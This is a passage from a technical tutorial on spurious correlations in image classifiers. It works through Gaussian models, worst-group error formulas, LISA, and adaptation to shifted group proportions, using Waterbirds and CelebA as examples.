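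In Waterbirds, it seems obvious that the bird is core and the background is spurious, because the researchers pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves. This is less obvious in ordinary wildlife photographs. Ducks spend more time on water than sparrows do, so a naturalist can reasonably use the habitat to identify a distant bird. Someone has to decide which variable is the label and which is the nuisance, and that requires knowing what the classifier is for and where people will use it.

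### The price of separation

Even when the core difference is identified, estimating it can take many samples. Suppose a class has $n$ samples, of which $pn$ are in its usual domain. The two domain means have variances $\sigma^2/(pn)$ and $\sigma^2/((1-p)n)$ in each coordinate. The balanced class mean gives each of them weight one half, so its variance is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{pn} + \frac{\sigma^2}{(1-p)n}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{4p(1-p)\,n} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho^2)},$$

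compared with about $\sigma^2/n$ for the raw mean. At $p = 0.95$ the variance is 5.3 times as large, and at $p = 0.99$ it is 25 times as large. Nearly all of it comes from the minority group, whose share of the variance is exactly $p$.

Adding majority samples hardly improves the precision of the balanced mean. With $m$ minority samples, its variance stays above $\sigma^2/(4m)$ however large the majority group becomes. The balanced waterbird mean therefore cannot be more precise than a raw mean of 224 images, because only 56 images show waterbirds over land. With the actual 1,057 images over water, it is about as precise as a raw mean of 213 images.

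Bailey and Cameron show how to find the smallest variance that any unbiased linear estimate of a class difference can have under additivity. If each line in the drawing is treated as a one-ohm resistor, this minimum is $\sigma^2$ times the resistance between the two classes. In the running model, current can flow from one class to the other through water or through land. Each route has resistance $1/(pn) + 1/((1-p)n)$, and two equal routes in parallel have half of that, which is $2/(n(1-\rho^2))$. The difference between the two balanced means has variance $2\sigma^2/(n(1-\rho^2))$, which equals the minimum, so no unbiased linear estimate can improve on it.

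The Waterbirds counts are less symmetrical, and there the choice of estimate matters a little:

| Estimate of the class difference | Variance per coordinate, in units of σ² | Relative to raw means |
|---|---|---|
| Raw class means | 0.0012 | 1 |
| Regression on class and background | 0.0047 | 4.0 |
| Balanced class means | 0.0061 | 5.2 |
| Comparison over water only | 0.0064 | 5.5 |

The last row requires no images of waterbirds over land. If the effects are additive, losing those 56 images raises the smallest possible variance by only about a third. The bigger problem is that without them, nobody could check whether the effects are additive.

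Since balancing removes bias but adds noise, the raw mean can be the more accurate of the two in a small dataset. Suppose the aim is to estimate the class mean in a balanced population, and measure the error by the expected squared distance over all $d$ coordinates. The raw mean has error of about $\sigma^2 d/n + \rho^2\lVert m_s\rVert^2$, where the second term is its squared bias. The balanced mean has error $\sigma^2 d/(n(1-\rho^2))$. Balancing therefore adds noise of

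$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

and removes a squared bias of $\rho^2\lVert m_s\rVert^2$. The factor $\rho^2$ cancels from the comparison, and the balanced mean is better once the class has more than about

$$n^* = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert m_s\rVert^2\,(1-\rho^2)}$$

samples. Take an invented case with $d = 2{,}048$, $\sigma = 1$, $\lVert m_s\rVert^2 = 4$ and $\rho = 0.9$. The break-even point is then $2{,}048/(4 \times 0.19)$, or about 2,700 samples per class, of which 135 would be in the minority group. With 1,113 samples, as many as there are waterbirds, the error is 5.1 for the raw mean and 9.7 for the balanced mean. With 10,000 samples, the errors are 3.4 and 1.1.

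A smaller squared distance doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes on the minority groups, because the raw mean's bias lies entirely along the background direction, while the balanced mean's extra noise is spread over 2,048 directions. In real embeddings, the noise differs between directions, so the total within-group variance replaces $\sigma^2 d$.

### Do the effects add up in real embeddings?

Recovering a missing group mean depends on additivity, which may hold for one network and kind of domain but not another. In *Beyond Domain-Level Adaptation*, Yue, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that it fails when the domains are styles of image. For example, a sketch changes a dog's fur and pose, but a chair's edges and viewpoint. They used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, on three datasets. Office31 has 31 kinds of office object from three sources, including a webcam and a shopping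 site. OfficeHome has 65 kinds of object in four styles, and DomainNet100 has 100 classes in six styles, including sketches, paintings and quick drawings.

For each class and domain, they calculated the shift from the class's average mean in the other domains to its mean in that domain, then subtracted the average shift of all other classes into the same domain. The result, called the *residual*, is the part of the domain's effect that is specific to the class. It would be zero if class and domain effects were additive, and with two classes and two domains it is the interaction contrast. They found that the shifts of four DomainNet100 classes into the sketch domain pointed in different directions and could not be reproduced by one shared shift.

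They also gave each residual a score for harm. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with an embedding of each class's text description, and the score is high if the residual points toward a wrong description more than toward the right one. They then subtracted the residuals from held-out test images, using the true labels, and measured how much the right class gained over its closest competitor. The table shows rank correlations across all class–domain pairs:

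| Dataset | Pairs | Harm score and gain | Residual length and gain | Harm score and test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office31 | 93 | 0.72 | −0.28 | −0.14 |
| OfficeHome | 260 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| DomainNet100 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

The high correlations between harm score and gain are weaker evidence than they look, because subtracting a vector that points toward the wrong class will usually help the right one, even if the vector is pure sampling noise. Yue and colleagues call this test a check of geometric consistency. The correlation with test error is more informative because it doesn't follow from the construction. It is fairly strong on DomainNet100 and absent on Office31, where they note there were few errors to explain.

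Their measurements don't show how large the interaction is, because they don't include the share of the variation between group means that the residuals account for. The length of a residual is a poor measure of the interaction, since noise alone can make it long. In the invented 2,048-dimensional case with the Waterbirds counts, the estimated interaction contrast would typically have a length of about 7 even with perfectly additive effects, while the true spurious difference has length 4.

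Additivity holds better when the domain is a background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between the embedding of a whole scene and the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The image–text networks CLIP and SigLIP2 had high values across several architectures, and SigLIP2's were substantially higher than those of comparable networks trained on labelled images or on images alone. Many experiments on Waterbirds use networks trained on labelled images, so additivity is a less safe assumption there. Cosine similarity also ignores length, and it can be high for any two embeddings if all embeddings share a large common component.

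A harder test is whether the sum picks out the right scene from many similar ones. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports such a test on 625 generated images, each with two objects in one of five patterns. An additive approximation found the exact scene 54% of the time, compared with 0.16% by chance. Additivity is therefore a reasonable description, but a different scene fitted better in the other 46% of cases.

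Classification accuracy can't replace these tests. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) constructs embeddings that are not the sum of a colour part and a shape part, yet linear classifiers predict both colour and shape from them with 100% accuracy. A network could therefore have perfect worst-group accuracy even if predicting a missing group mean from the other three gives the wrong result.

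### Unlabelled data in place of additivity

Additivity is not needed if images from the missing group are available, even without class labels. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies a labelled source population with three groups and a target population with all four. In its Waterbirds experiment, the source has no waterbirds over water, and the target images have background labels but no bird labels.

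They assume that the distribution of features within each group is the same in both populations. The target's water images are then a mixture of landbirds, whose distribution over water is known from the source, and waterbirds, whose distribution is unknown. If waterbirds make up a share $v$ of these images and $\bar x$ is the mean of them all, the missing group mean is

$$\mu_{+,+} = \mu_{-,+} + \frac{\bar x - \mu_{-,+}}{v}.$$

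We still need to find $v$. In the running example with equal groups, $\bar x = (0,2)$ and $\mu_{-,+} = (-1,2)$. Setting $v = \tfrac12$ gives the correct mean, $(1,2)$. But $v = 1$ gives $(0,2)$, which also fits the data if we suppose that every bird over water is a waterbird and half of them happen to look like landbirds.

To rule out such explanations, Ying and colleagues assume an *anchor set*, a region of feature space that contains landbirds over water but no waterbirds over water. If images from that region are half as common among the target's water images as among the source's landbirds over water, then half of the target's water images must be landbirds. Gaussian groups don't strictly satisfy this condition because they overlap everywhere. The proportion of waterbirds approaches zero only far from their centre, where there are few samples to estimate it from.

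Given $v$, the probability that a target image $x$ over water shows a waterbird is

$$1 - (1-v)\,\frac{p_{-,+}(x)}{p_{\text{target, water}}(x)} ,$$

where $p_{-,+}$ is the density of landbirds over water and the denominator is the density of all water images in the target. They don't need to model either density, since a classifier trained to distinguish source from target images over water gives the ratio. Over land, both birds appear in the source, so they only have to adjust for the change in proportions. They estimate the new proportions by finding the mixture of the two source groups that best matches the target's land images.

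In their simulation, the four group means are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Adding two of them and subtracting a third gives $(-1,1,1,0)$ for the missing mean, whose true value is $(0,0,0,1)$, so additive extrapolation would fail badly. Their method still had better accuracy and F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) than the source classifier, whether unchanged or corrected only for the overall share of each class.

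On Waterbirds, they used embeddings from pretrained networks without further training and repeated each setting 50 times with different random splits. Their method did best in most settings. Its lead was clearest when the source contained 70% of the landbirds over water, the only source group with a water background. It could fall behind both simpler methods when waterbirds over land or landbirds over land became very rare in either population, which is close to having a second group missing.

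The method also needs more assumptions as the number of classes grows. With three classes and two backgrounds, one missing group requires three anchor sets instead of one. If the target contains a background that never appears in the source, such as sky, the identification argument no longer applies.

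## How do shifted class means cause errors when the correlation changes?

In the running model, the two class means are $\pm w$, where $w = m_c + \rho\,m_s$. Their midpoint is the origin, so the nearest-class-mean classifier labels a sample by the sign of $w\cdot x$. Its accuracy in a group depends on how far the group's centre lies from the boundary, relative to the noise.

Let $C = \lVert m_c\rVert^2$ and $S = \lVert m_s\rVert^2$. Because $m_c$ and $m_s$ are at right angles, the average score of a waterbird is $C + \rho S$ over water and $C - \rho S$ over land. The noise in the score has standard deviation $\sigma\lVert w\rVert = \sigma\sqrt{C+\rho^2 S}$ in every group. Landbirds have the same scores with the opposite sign, so the accuracies in the majority groups (plus sign) and the minority groups (minus sign) are

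$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{C \pm \rho S}{\sigma\sqrt{C+\rho^2 S}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Behnia and colleagues use the general form of this calculation, which holds for any linear rule through the origin.

In the worked example, $C = 1$, $S = 4$, $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.95$. The classifier that uses the raw means labels 98.7% of the majority samples correctly but only 10.3% of the minority samples. With balanced means, the second coordinate has no effect on the prediction, and the accuracy is $\Phi(1) = 84.1\%$ in all four groups. The raw means still give a higher average accuracy, 94.3%, on data with the training mix.

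Minority accuracy falls below 50% once $\rho S > C$, which never happens if $S < C$. In the example, the threshold is $\rho = 0.25$ ($p = 0.625$), a fairly weak correlation. The threshold doesn't depend on the noise level. Past it, less noise lowers minority accuracy, because the minority samples cluster more tightly on the wrong side of the boundary. Halving $\sigma$ in the example lowers minority accuracy from 10.3% to 0.6%.

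When only one class has a strong usual domain, the errors are less symmetrical. In CelebA's training set, nearly all blond people are women, but only about half of the others are. With these shares and the worked example's invented effect sizes, the boundary tilts toward gender and moves toward the women's side. The resulting accuracies are 93% for blond women, 13% for blond men, 52% for non-blond women and 99.6% for non-blond men. Accuracy is much lower for non-blond women than for non-blond men because the blond mean is computed mostly from women.

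### How LDA reduces the error

The within-class variance is $\sigma^2 + (1-\rho^2)S$ along $m_s$ and $\sigma^2$ in every direction at right angles to it, so the LDA direction is $m_c + k\,m_s$ with

$$k = \frac{\rho}{1 + (1-\rho^2)S/\sigma^2},$$

and its group accuracies follow from the formula above with $k$ in place of $\rho$. In the example $k$ is 0.51 instead of 0.9, which gives 98.3% in the majority groups and 23.2% in the minority groups.

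| $p$ | Nearest class mean: majority | Nearest class mean: minority | LDA: majority | LDA: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.75 | 98.3% | 24.0% | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| 0.95 | 98.7% | 10.3% | 98.3% | 23.2% |
| 0.99 | 98.7% | 9.2% | 98.7% | 11.3% |
| 1.00 | 98.7% | 9.0% | 98.7% | 9.0% |

LDA's minority accuracy stays above 50% until $p$ reaches 0.86. The protection fades as the minority samples disappear, because $k$ then approaches 1.

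### How much evidence the background provides

The most accurate classifier for the training distribution is the Bayes rule, which picks the class with the higher probability given $x$. Each class is a mixture of two Gaussians, with weight $p$ on its usual domain and $1-p$ on the other. Dividing the density of one class by that of the other and taking the logarithm gives, with $t = m_s\cdot x/\sigma^2$,

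$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)} = \frac{2\,m_c\cdot x}{\sigma^2} + \log\frac{p\,e^{t} + (1-p)\,e^{-t}}{(1-p)\,e^{t} + p\,e^{-t}} .$$

The first term comes from the bird and grows without limit as the bird features become clearer. The second term comes from the background, and its magnitude can't exceed $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because even when the background is certainly water, only a share $p$ of birds on water are waterbirds. At $p = 0.95$, the cap is $\log 19 \approx 2.94$.

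Near $t=0$, where the background is ambiguous, the second term of the Bayes rule is approximately $2\rho t$, so the Bayes rule gives the two directions the same relative weight as the nearest-class-mean rule. Further out, the Bayes term levels off, while the corresponding term in a linear rule keeps growing at the same rate. For an image with a typical land background, $x_2 = -2$, the nearest-class-mean classifier labels the bird a waterbird only if the first coordinate exceeds 3.6. The threshold is 2.05 for LDA and 1.47 for the Bayes rule. Moving the background to $x_2 = -4$ doubles the two linear thresholds but barely changes the Bayes threshold.

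The Bayes rule's accuracy, computed by numerical integration, is 98.2% in the majority groups, 36.4% in the minority groups and 95.1% on average under the training mix. So most minority errors in the example would remain even with the best possible classifier for the training distribution. These errors come from maximising average accuracy on that distribution, and restricting the classifier to a linear form adds more.

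For worst-group accuracy, the balanced rule is the best linear rule in this example. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, prove this in a Gaussian model with the same strengths, 1 for the core feature and 2 for the spurious one. For a rule $m_c + k\,m_s$, the worst group's margin is

$$\frac{C - |k|\,S}{\sqrt{C+k^2S}} \le \sqrt{C},$$

with equality only at $k=0$. No linear rule without an intercept can therefore have a worst-group error below $\Phi(-1) = 15.9\%$.

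The paper compares the balanced rule's 15.9% error with that of two specialist classifiers, one for the majority groups and one for the minority groups, which each have an error of $\Phi(-\sqrt5) = 1.3\%$. It uses the 14.6-point gap to argue for a network that sends easy and hard samples to separate output heads. But a specialist only has this error if something else has already identified whether the image belongs to a majority or a minority group. In the Gaussian model, no classifier that sees only $x$ can have a worst-group error below 15.9%, because worst-group error is at least the average error under an equal mix of the groups, and the balanced rule is the Bayes rule for that mix. Separate heads may still help real networks, where the groups can be easier to tell apart, but this calculation doesn't establish that.

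### The worst-group formula of Park and colleagues

Park and colleagues derive the error of the trained classifier directly from the core and spurious differences. They assume that:

- the embeddings in each group are Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$;
- the core difference is the same in every domain and the spurious difference is the same in every class;
- the two classes are equally common, and so are the two domains;
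- the minority groups have almost no samples.

Their Proposition 1 gives the direction of the classifier that minimises the expected cross-entropy, the usual classification loss:

$$\beta \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\Delta_{\text{core}}+\Delta_{\text{spur}}).$$

When $\rho=1$, the minority groups are empty, so each class is a single Gaussian. The two Gaussians have the same covariance $\Sigma$, so the log-odds between them are linear in $x$. Logistic regression can represent these log-odds exactly, so its minimiser points in the direction of $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the difference between the class means. This difference is $\Delta_{\text{core}}+\Delta_{\text{spur}}$.

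Theorem 1 then sets the threshold at the overall mean and calculates the error in each group. Write $\lVert\beta\rVert_\Sigma = \sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\beta}$ for the standard deviation of the score within a group. The four errors are:

| Group | Seen in training | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds over water | yes | $\Phi\big(-\beta^\top(\Delta_{\text{core}}+\Delta_{\text{spur}})/2\lVert\beta\rVert_\Sigma\big)$ |
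| Landbirds over land | yes | the same |
| Waterbirds over land | no | $\Phi\big(\beta^\top(\Delta_{\text{spur}}-\Delta_{\text{core}})/2\lVert\beta\rVert_\Sigma\big)$ |
| Landbirds over water | no | the same |

The unseen groups have the larger error whenever $\beta^\top\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ is positive. Park and colleagues write the worst-group error as

$$\Phi\Big(\pm\tfrac12\operatorname{cor}(\beta,\Delta_{\text{spur}})\lVert\Delta_{\text{spur}}\rVert_\Sigma - \tfrac12\operatorname{cor}(\beta,\Delta_{\text{core}})\lVert\Delta_{\text{core}}\rVert_\Sigma\Big),$$

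where $\operatorname{cor}(\beta,v) = \beta^\top v/(\lVert\beta\rVert_\Sigma\lVert v\rVert_\Sigma)$ and the plus sign applies when the unseen groups are worst.

In the worked example at $\rho=1$, $\Sigma$ is the identity and $\beta = (2,4)$. Then $\beta^\top\Delta_{\text{spur}} = 16$, $\beta^\top\Delta_{\text{core}} = 4$ and $\lVert\beta\rVert = \sqrt{20}$. The error in the unseen groups is $\Phi(12/(2\sqrt{20})) = \Phi(1.34) = 91\%$, which matches the 9.0% accuracy in the last row of the LDA table.

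A difference $v$ affects the error only through $\beta^\top v/\lVert\beta\rVert_\Sigma$, which is the product of its alignment with the classifier, $\operatorname{cor}(\beta,v)$, and its magnitude, $\lVert v\rVert_\Sigma$. Park and colleagues describe alignment and magnitude as separate influences on the error, but the magnitude is also in the denominator of the alignment, so it cancels. If the spurious difference grows only in directions that the classifier ignores, its magnitude increases, its alignment falls, and the error stays the same.

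Inserting the direction from Proposition 1 into the formula gives a simpler condition. In the product $(\Delta_{\text{spur}}-\Delta_{\text{core}})^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\Delta_{\text{spur}}+\Delta_{\text{core}})$ the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta_{\text{spur}}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_{\text{spur}} - \Delta_{\text{core}}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_{\text{core}} .$$

When the correlation is perfect, the classifier therefore misclassifies most samples from the unseen groups if and only if the spurious difference is longer than the core difference, with both measured in units of noise ($S > C$ in the running model).

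Only Proposition 1 requires the minority groups to be almost empty. If both classes and both domains are equally common, the overall mean lies at the centre of the rectangle for any $\rho$, so the four error formulas hold for any direction $\beta$. For example, with the nearest-class-mean direction for $p = 0.95$, they give the 89.7% minority error calculated above. The direction in Proposition 1 is wrong at weaker correlations. It would imply a minority error of 91% at every $p$, whereas the error of LDA is 77% at $p = 0.95$ and 31% at $p = 0.75$. Sagawa and colleagues obtained a similar expression for overparameterised models, which have more parameters than training samples. Their expression has extra terms for the noise that such models memorise.

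### The earlier theory behind it

Park and colleagues take their Gaussian setting from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which used it to analyse a training method called LISA. The earlier theory covers more cases because it allows each minority group to have a share $\alpha$ of all samples. In the running model, $\alpha = (1-p)/2$, or 2.5% at $p=0.95$.

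Yao and colleagues minimise the squared error instead of the cross-entropy. In the notation used here, the direction of their classifier is

$$\beta \propto \big(\Sigma + p(1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{spur}}\Delta_{\text{spur}}^\top\big)^{-1}\big(\Delta_{\text{core}}+\rho\,\Delta_{\text{spur}}\big).$$

Since $4p(1-p) = 1-\rho^2$ and $\Delta_{\text{spur}} = 2m_s$, the bracket is the within-class covariance of the running model, and the direction is the LDA direction. Setting $p=1$ gives the direction in Proposition 1. Their appendix also gives the worst-group error when there are no minority samples. Substituting $\Delta_{\text{core}}+\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ for the difference between the class means in that formula gives Theorem 1.

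They used this to compare ways of blending training samples. Mixup, an existing technique, replaces two random samples with a weighted average of their features and labels, using the same weights for both. Mixup multiplies the covariance of the features and their covariance with the label by the same factor, so it changes neither the classifier's direction nor the worst-group error. LISA restricts the pairs to samples with the same class and different domains, or with the same domain and different classes. With either kind of pair, the covariance between features and label becomes proportional to $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ alone. In the running model, the classifier then uses only $m_c$ and has the balanced accuracy of 84.1% in every group.

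The experiments roughly agree with the prediction about ordinary mixup on three of the four datasets. Worst-group accuracy with mixup was 56.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. It was 46.4% on CelebA, compared with 47.8%, and 3.1% on coloured digits, compared with 0.0%. On CivilComments, where the correlation is weak, mixup raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 67.2%, so mixup can help in ways that the Gaussian theory leaves out.

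Their first theorem states that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ordinary training or mixup if the domain-specific class difference points in a sufficiently different direction from the raw class difference. When the gap between these differences is $\rho\,\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, the exact condition requires the core and spurious differences to point partly in opposite directions. They are at right angles in the running model, so the condition narrowly fails. Direct calculation shows that LISA still has the lower worst-group error there, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

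The theorem also has a remainder for sampling error, of order $d/(\alpha n)$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha n$ is the number of samples in a minority group. With 2,048 embedding features and 56 images of waterbirds over land, this ratio would be about 37. A difference between two error rates can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a dataset like Waterbirds.

### Changing the mix of test images

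Suppose that a share $p'$ of the test samples follows the old correlation. If $A_{\text{maj}}$ and $A_{\text{min}}$ are a classifier's accuracies in the majority and minority groups, its average accuracy is

$$p' A_{\text{maj}} + (1-p')A_{\text{min}},$$

which is a straight line in $p'$. For the nearest-class-mean classifier of the worked example it rises from 10.3% at $p'=0$ to 98.7% at $p'=1$. It crosses the balanced classifier's 84.1% at about $p' = 0.83$. The first three rows below keep the classifier trained at $p = 0.95$, while the last row uses the Bayes rule for the test share itself.

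| Classifier | $p'=0.95$ | $0.75$ | $0.50$ | $0.25$ | $0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 94.3% | 76.6% | 54.5% | 32.4% | 14.8% |
| LDA | 94.6% | 79.6% | 60.8% | 42.0% | 27.0% |
| Bayes rule for $p=0.95$ | 95.1% | 82.7% | 67.3% | 51.9% | 39.5% |
| Balanced class means | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Bayes rule for the test share | 95.1% | 87.1% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 95.1% |

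LDA does better than the balanced classifier only when $p' > 0.81$, and the fixed Bayes rule does so only when $p' > 0.77$. All three therefore lose their advantage well before the correlation disappears.

Accuracy is linear in $p'$, so when the future correlation is uncertain, the expected value of $p'$ is enough to compare expected accuracies. Suppose the share has a two-thirds chance of staying at 0.95 and a one-third chance of becoming 0.5. The expected share is 0.80, so the balanced means have a higher expected accuracy than the raw means or LDA, even though the correlation will probably stay the same.

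The last row shows the main reason to keep spurious features. If the classifier knows the new correlation, the background never reduces its average accuracy, and it helps whenever $p'$ differs from 0.5. At $p'=0.05$ the background is as informative as before, but it now indicates the opposite class, since most birds over water are landbirds.

### Adapting to the new correlation

*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument with a medical analogy. A positive test for a disease means less when the disease is rare in the patient's population, so a doctor should take its prevalence into account. Likewise, if a chest X-ray reveals the patient's sex and the disease is more common in one sex at that hospital, ignoring the patient's sex lowers accuracy.

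Their method assumes subpopulation shift, in which only the proportions of the groups change. Each group is a combination of class and domain, and they train a network to predict it. For a new population, they divide each group's predicted probability by its share of the training data and multiply by its share of the new population. They then rescale the results to sum to 1 and add up the probabilities of the groups in each class.

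With the training shares of the worked example, an image at $(1,-2)$, the centre of the waterbirds over land, has a 28% probability of showing a waterbird. If all four groups are equally common in the new population, we multiply the probability of each minority group by $0.25/0.025 = 10$ and that of each majority group by $0.25/0.475 \approx 0.53$. After we rescale the results to sum to 1, the probability of a waterbird is 88%.

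The new group shares are usually unknown, so Sun and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled test images with the expectation–maximisation algorithm. It starts from the training shares, calculates the group probabilities of every test image, takes their averages as the new shares, and repeats both steps until the shares settle. There is a single best solution as long as the features carry enough information to tell the groups apart. The probabilities must also be accurate, meaning that about 70% of the images given a 70% probability of belonging to a group do belong to it. Networks often produce inaccurate probabilities, so Sun and colleagues first correct them using labelled validation data.

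Having more test images also makes the estimate of the new correlation more precise. In the running model, a simple estimate is the average of $x_1x_2/2$. When the true correlation is zero, the resulting estimate of $p'$ has a standard error of 0.10 with 64 images and 0.035 with 512.

Sun and colleagues trained on coloured digits and on CheXpert X-rays with a majority share of 95%, then tested on 21 mixes ranging from full correlation to full reversal. In the X-ray task, the label was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the domain was the patient's sex. They measured AUC, the probability that a random positive sample gets a higher score than a random negative one. With ordinary training, AUC fell steadily as the correlation moved away from its training value. Two methods that aim for balanced groups had nearly constant AUC. The adapted classifiers had a U-shaped AUC curve, equal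 to the balanced methods at zero correlation and higher elsewhere, consistent with the last row of the table above. Their results were closer to those of a classifier that knew the true shares with 512 digits than with 64.

In these experiments they created the changes in correlation themselves by resampling, so the group distributions really were fixed. Their results on standard benchmarks are more mixed:

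| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training on equal-sized groups | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.2% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| CelebA | 95.9% | 93.4% | 95.6% |
| MultiNLI | 82.7% | 72.2% | 82.6% |
| CivilComments | 88.0% | 79.6% | 85.0% |

These are average accuracies. The mix of groups hardly changes between training and test in CelebA and MultiNLI, so adaptation can't improve accuracy much there. On CivilComments it did worse than ordinary training. On Waterbirds it did best, but its gain over using equal-sized groups is weak evidence for using the background, which does not help predict the type of bird in the test set. The gain more likely comes from the class proportions, since about 78% of the test images are landbirds and using equal-sized groups treats the two classes as equally common.

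The method needs domain labels for all, or at least many, of the training images. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) presents an alternative that needs no domain labels but requires training data from several environments with different correlations. It divides the features into stable ones, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and unstable ones. The classifier uses the stable features to assign provisional labels to the unlabelled test data, then uses these to learn how the unstable features relate to the label in that data.

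In the running model $x_1$ is stable and $x_2$ is unstable. Provisional labels from the sign of $x_1$ are correct 84.1% of the time. Suppose that 25% of the birds over land in the new population are waterbirds. Among images that clearly show land, the proportion with the provisional label "waterbird" is then

$$0.25 \times 0.841 + 0.75\times 0.159 = 0.329 .$$

Because we know the error rate of the provisional labels, we can solve this equation for the true share, which is $(0.329-0.159)/(0.841-0.159) = 0.25$. The classifier then adds the log-odds from the background to those from the bird, which gives the Bayes rule for the new population. Training both parts together on the provisional labels would fail because the stable part produced those labels and already predicts them perfectly, so the unstable part would have nothing to learn.

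According to *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, this works in theory with enough unlabelled data, even if the stable features predict the class barely better than chance. The amount of data needed can be large. If the labels are correct 55% of the time, we divide by 0.10 instead of 0.68, so errors in the estimated proportions grow nearly sevenfold and the required sample grows almost 50-fold.

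The key assumption is that stable and unstable features are independent within each class and environment. The running model satisfies this assumption, but the floating-bird feature violates it. Sun and colleagues' method can handle such a feature because it allows any distribution within a group, as long as that distribution stays the same.

Both methods become harder to use when there are many nuisance variables at once, such as age, sex and hospital, because each added variable multiplies the number of groups. In *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration* (2024), Nguyen, Wang and colleagues present a later method designed for this situation. It also adjusts predictions with unlabelled data from the new site, and they report that it outperformed competing methods on several real and synthetic datasets.

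A rule with higher average accuracy can still make more errors in the minority groups. At $p'=0.95$, the fully adapted rule has an average accuracy of 95.1%, but its accuracy on waterbirds over land is only 36.4%. The balanced rule's average accuracy is 11 points lower, but its accuracy on that group is 84.1%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that equal treatment may rule out using a feature such as sex, whatever its effect on accuracy. The case for adaptation is strongest when average accuracy is the goal, unlabelled data from the new population are available, and the new correlation is strong. At $p'=0.75$, adapting the balanced rule with perfect knowledge of the shares raises average accuracy by only 3 points.

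### When the test images come from a new domain

Suppose the new images show birds against the sky, which adds a vector $s$ to every embedding in place of $\pm m_s$. For a linear rule $w$ through the origin, the accuracy for class $y$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot m_c + y\,w\cdot s}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right).$$

The new domain helps one class and harms the other, unless $s$ is at right angles to $w$. If the sky is neutral ($s = 0$), the nearest-class-mean classifier is 68.6% accurate for both birds, compared with 84.1% for balanced means. Its accuracy is lower because the weight on $x_2$ adds noise even when the background isn't misleading.

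If the sky lies in the same direction as water but twice as far out, $s = 2m_s$, the accuracy for landbirds falls to 0.1%, compared with a worst-group accuracy of 10.3% on the original domains. The Bayes rule trained at $p=0.95$ still labels 32% of these landbirds correctly because of its cap.

Accuracy with balanced means stays at 84.1% as long as $s$ is at right angles to $m_c$. If a new camera instead adds $0.5\,m_c$ to every embedding, accuracy becomes 93% for waterbirds and 69% for landbirds. Adapting to new group shares lowers average accuracy further in this case. Suppose all four groups are equally common in the camera's pictures. The method assumes that each group's distribution is fixed, so it treats the shift as an increase in waterbirds and estimates their share at about 70% instead of the true 50%. Accuracy for landbirds then falls to about 53%, and the average falls from 81%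 to 75%.

In a second theorem, Yao and colleagues prove that LISA also has a lower error than ordinary training in a new domain, provided that the class difference and the covariance stay the same there and the direction of the new domain meets further conditions. They also varied the distance between training and test backgrounds on MetaShift, an image dataset with two classes. As the distance grew from 0.44 to 1.43, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.1% to 33.2% with ordinary training and from 81.3% to 37.5% with LISA. The gap between the methods widened from about 1 point to 4, but LISA still lost nearly as much accuracy as ordinary training, which suggests that distant backgrounds also changed parts of the embedding that LISA does not correct.

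## Does training by gradient descent reproduce the shift?

Most classifiers in practice learn by gradient descent, which adjusts their weights at each step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Gradient descent never computes a class mean, but its first step points along the difference between the class means.

### The first step

Take logistic regression in the running model, without an intercept. Its loss for one sample is $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$. The product $y\,w\cdot x$ is the sample's *margin*, which is positive if the prediction is correct and grows with the classifier's confidence. With learning rate $\eta$, one step adds

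$$\eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\,y_i x_i,\qquad r_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,y_i\,w\cdot x_i}}$$

to the weights, so $r_i$ is the influence of sample $i$ on that step. If the weights start at zero, every margin is zero and every $r_i$ is one half. The first step therefore follows the plain average of $y_i x_i$, whose expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[yx] = m_c + \mathbb{E}[ya]\,m_s = m_c + \rho\,m_s .$$

This is half the difference between the class means. After one step at any learning rate, the model is the nearest-class-mean classifier, which has 10.3% minority accuracy in the worked example.

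The loss function hardly matters at this point, because squared error and the exponential loss also treat all samples alike when the weights are zero. Unequal class sizes matter more. In Waterbirds, the landbird mean would count 3.3 times as much as the waterbird mean in the average of $y_i x_i$. If we first subtract the overall mean from every feature, the step again points along $\mu_+-\mu_-$.

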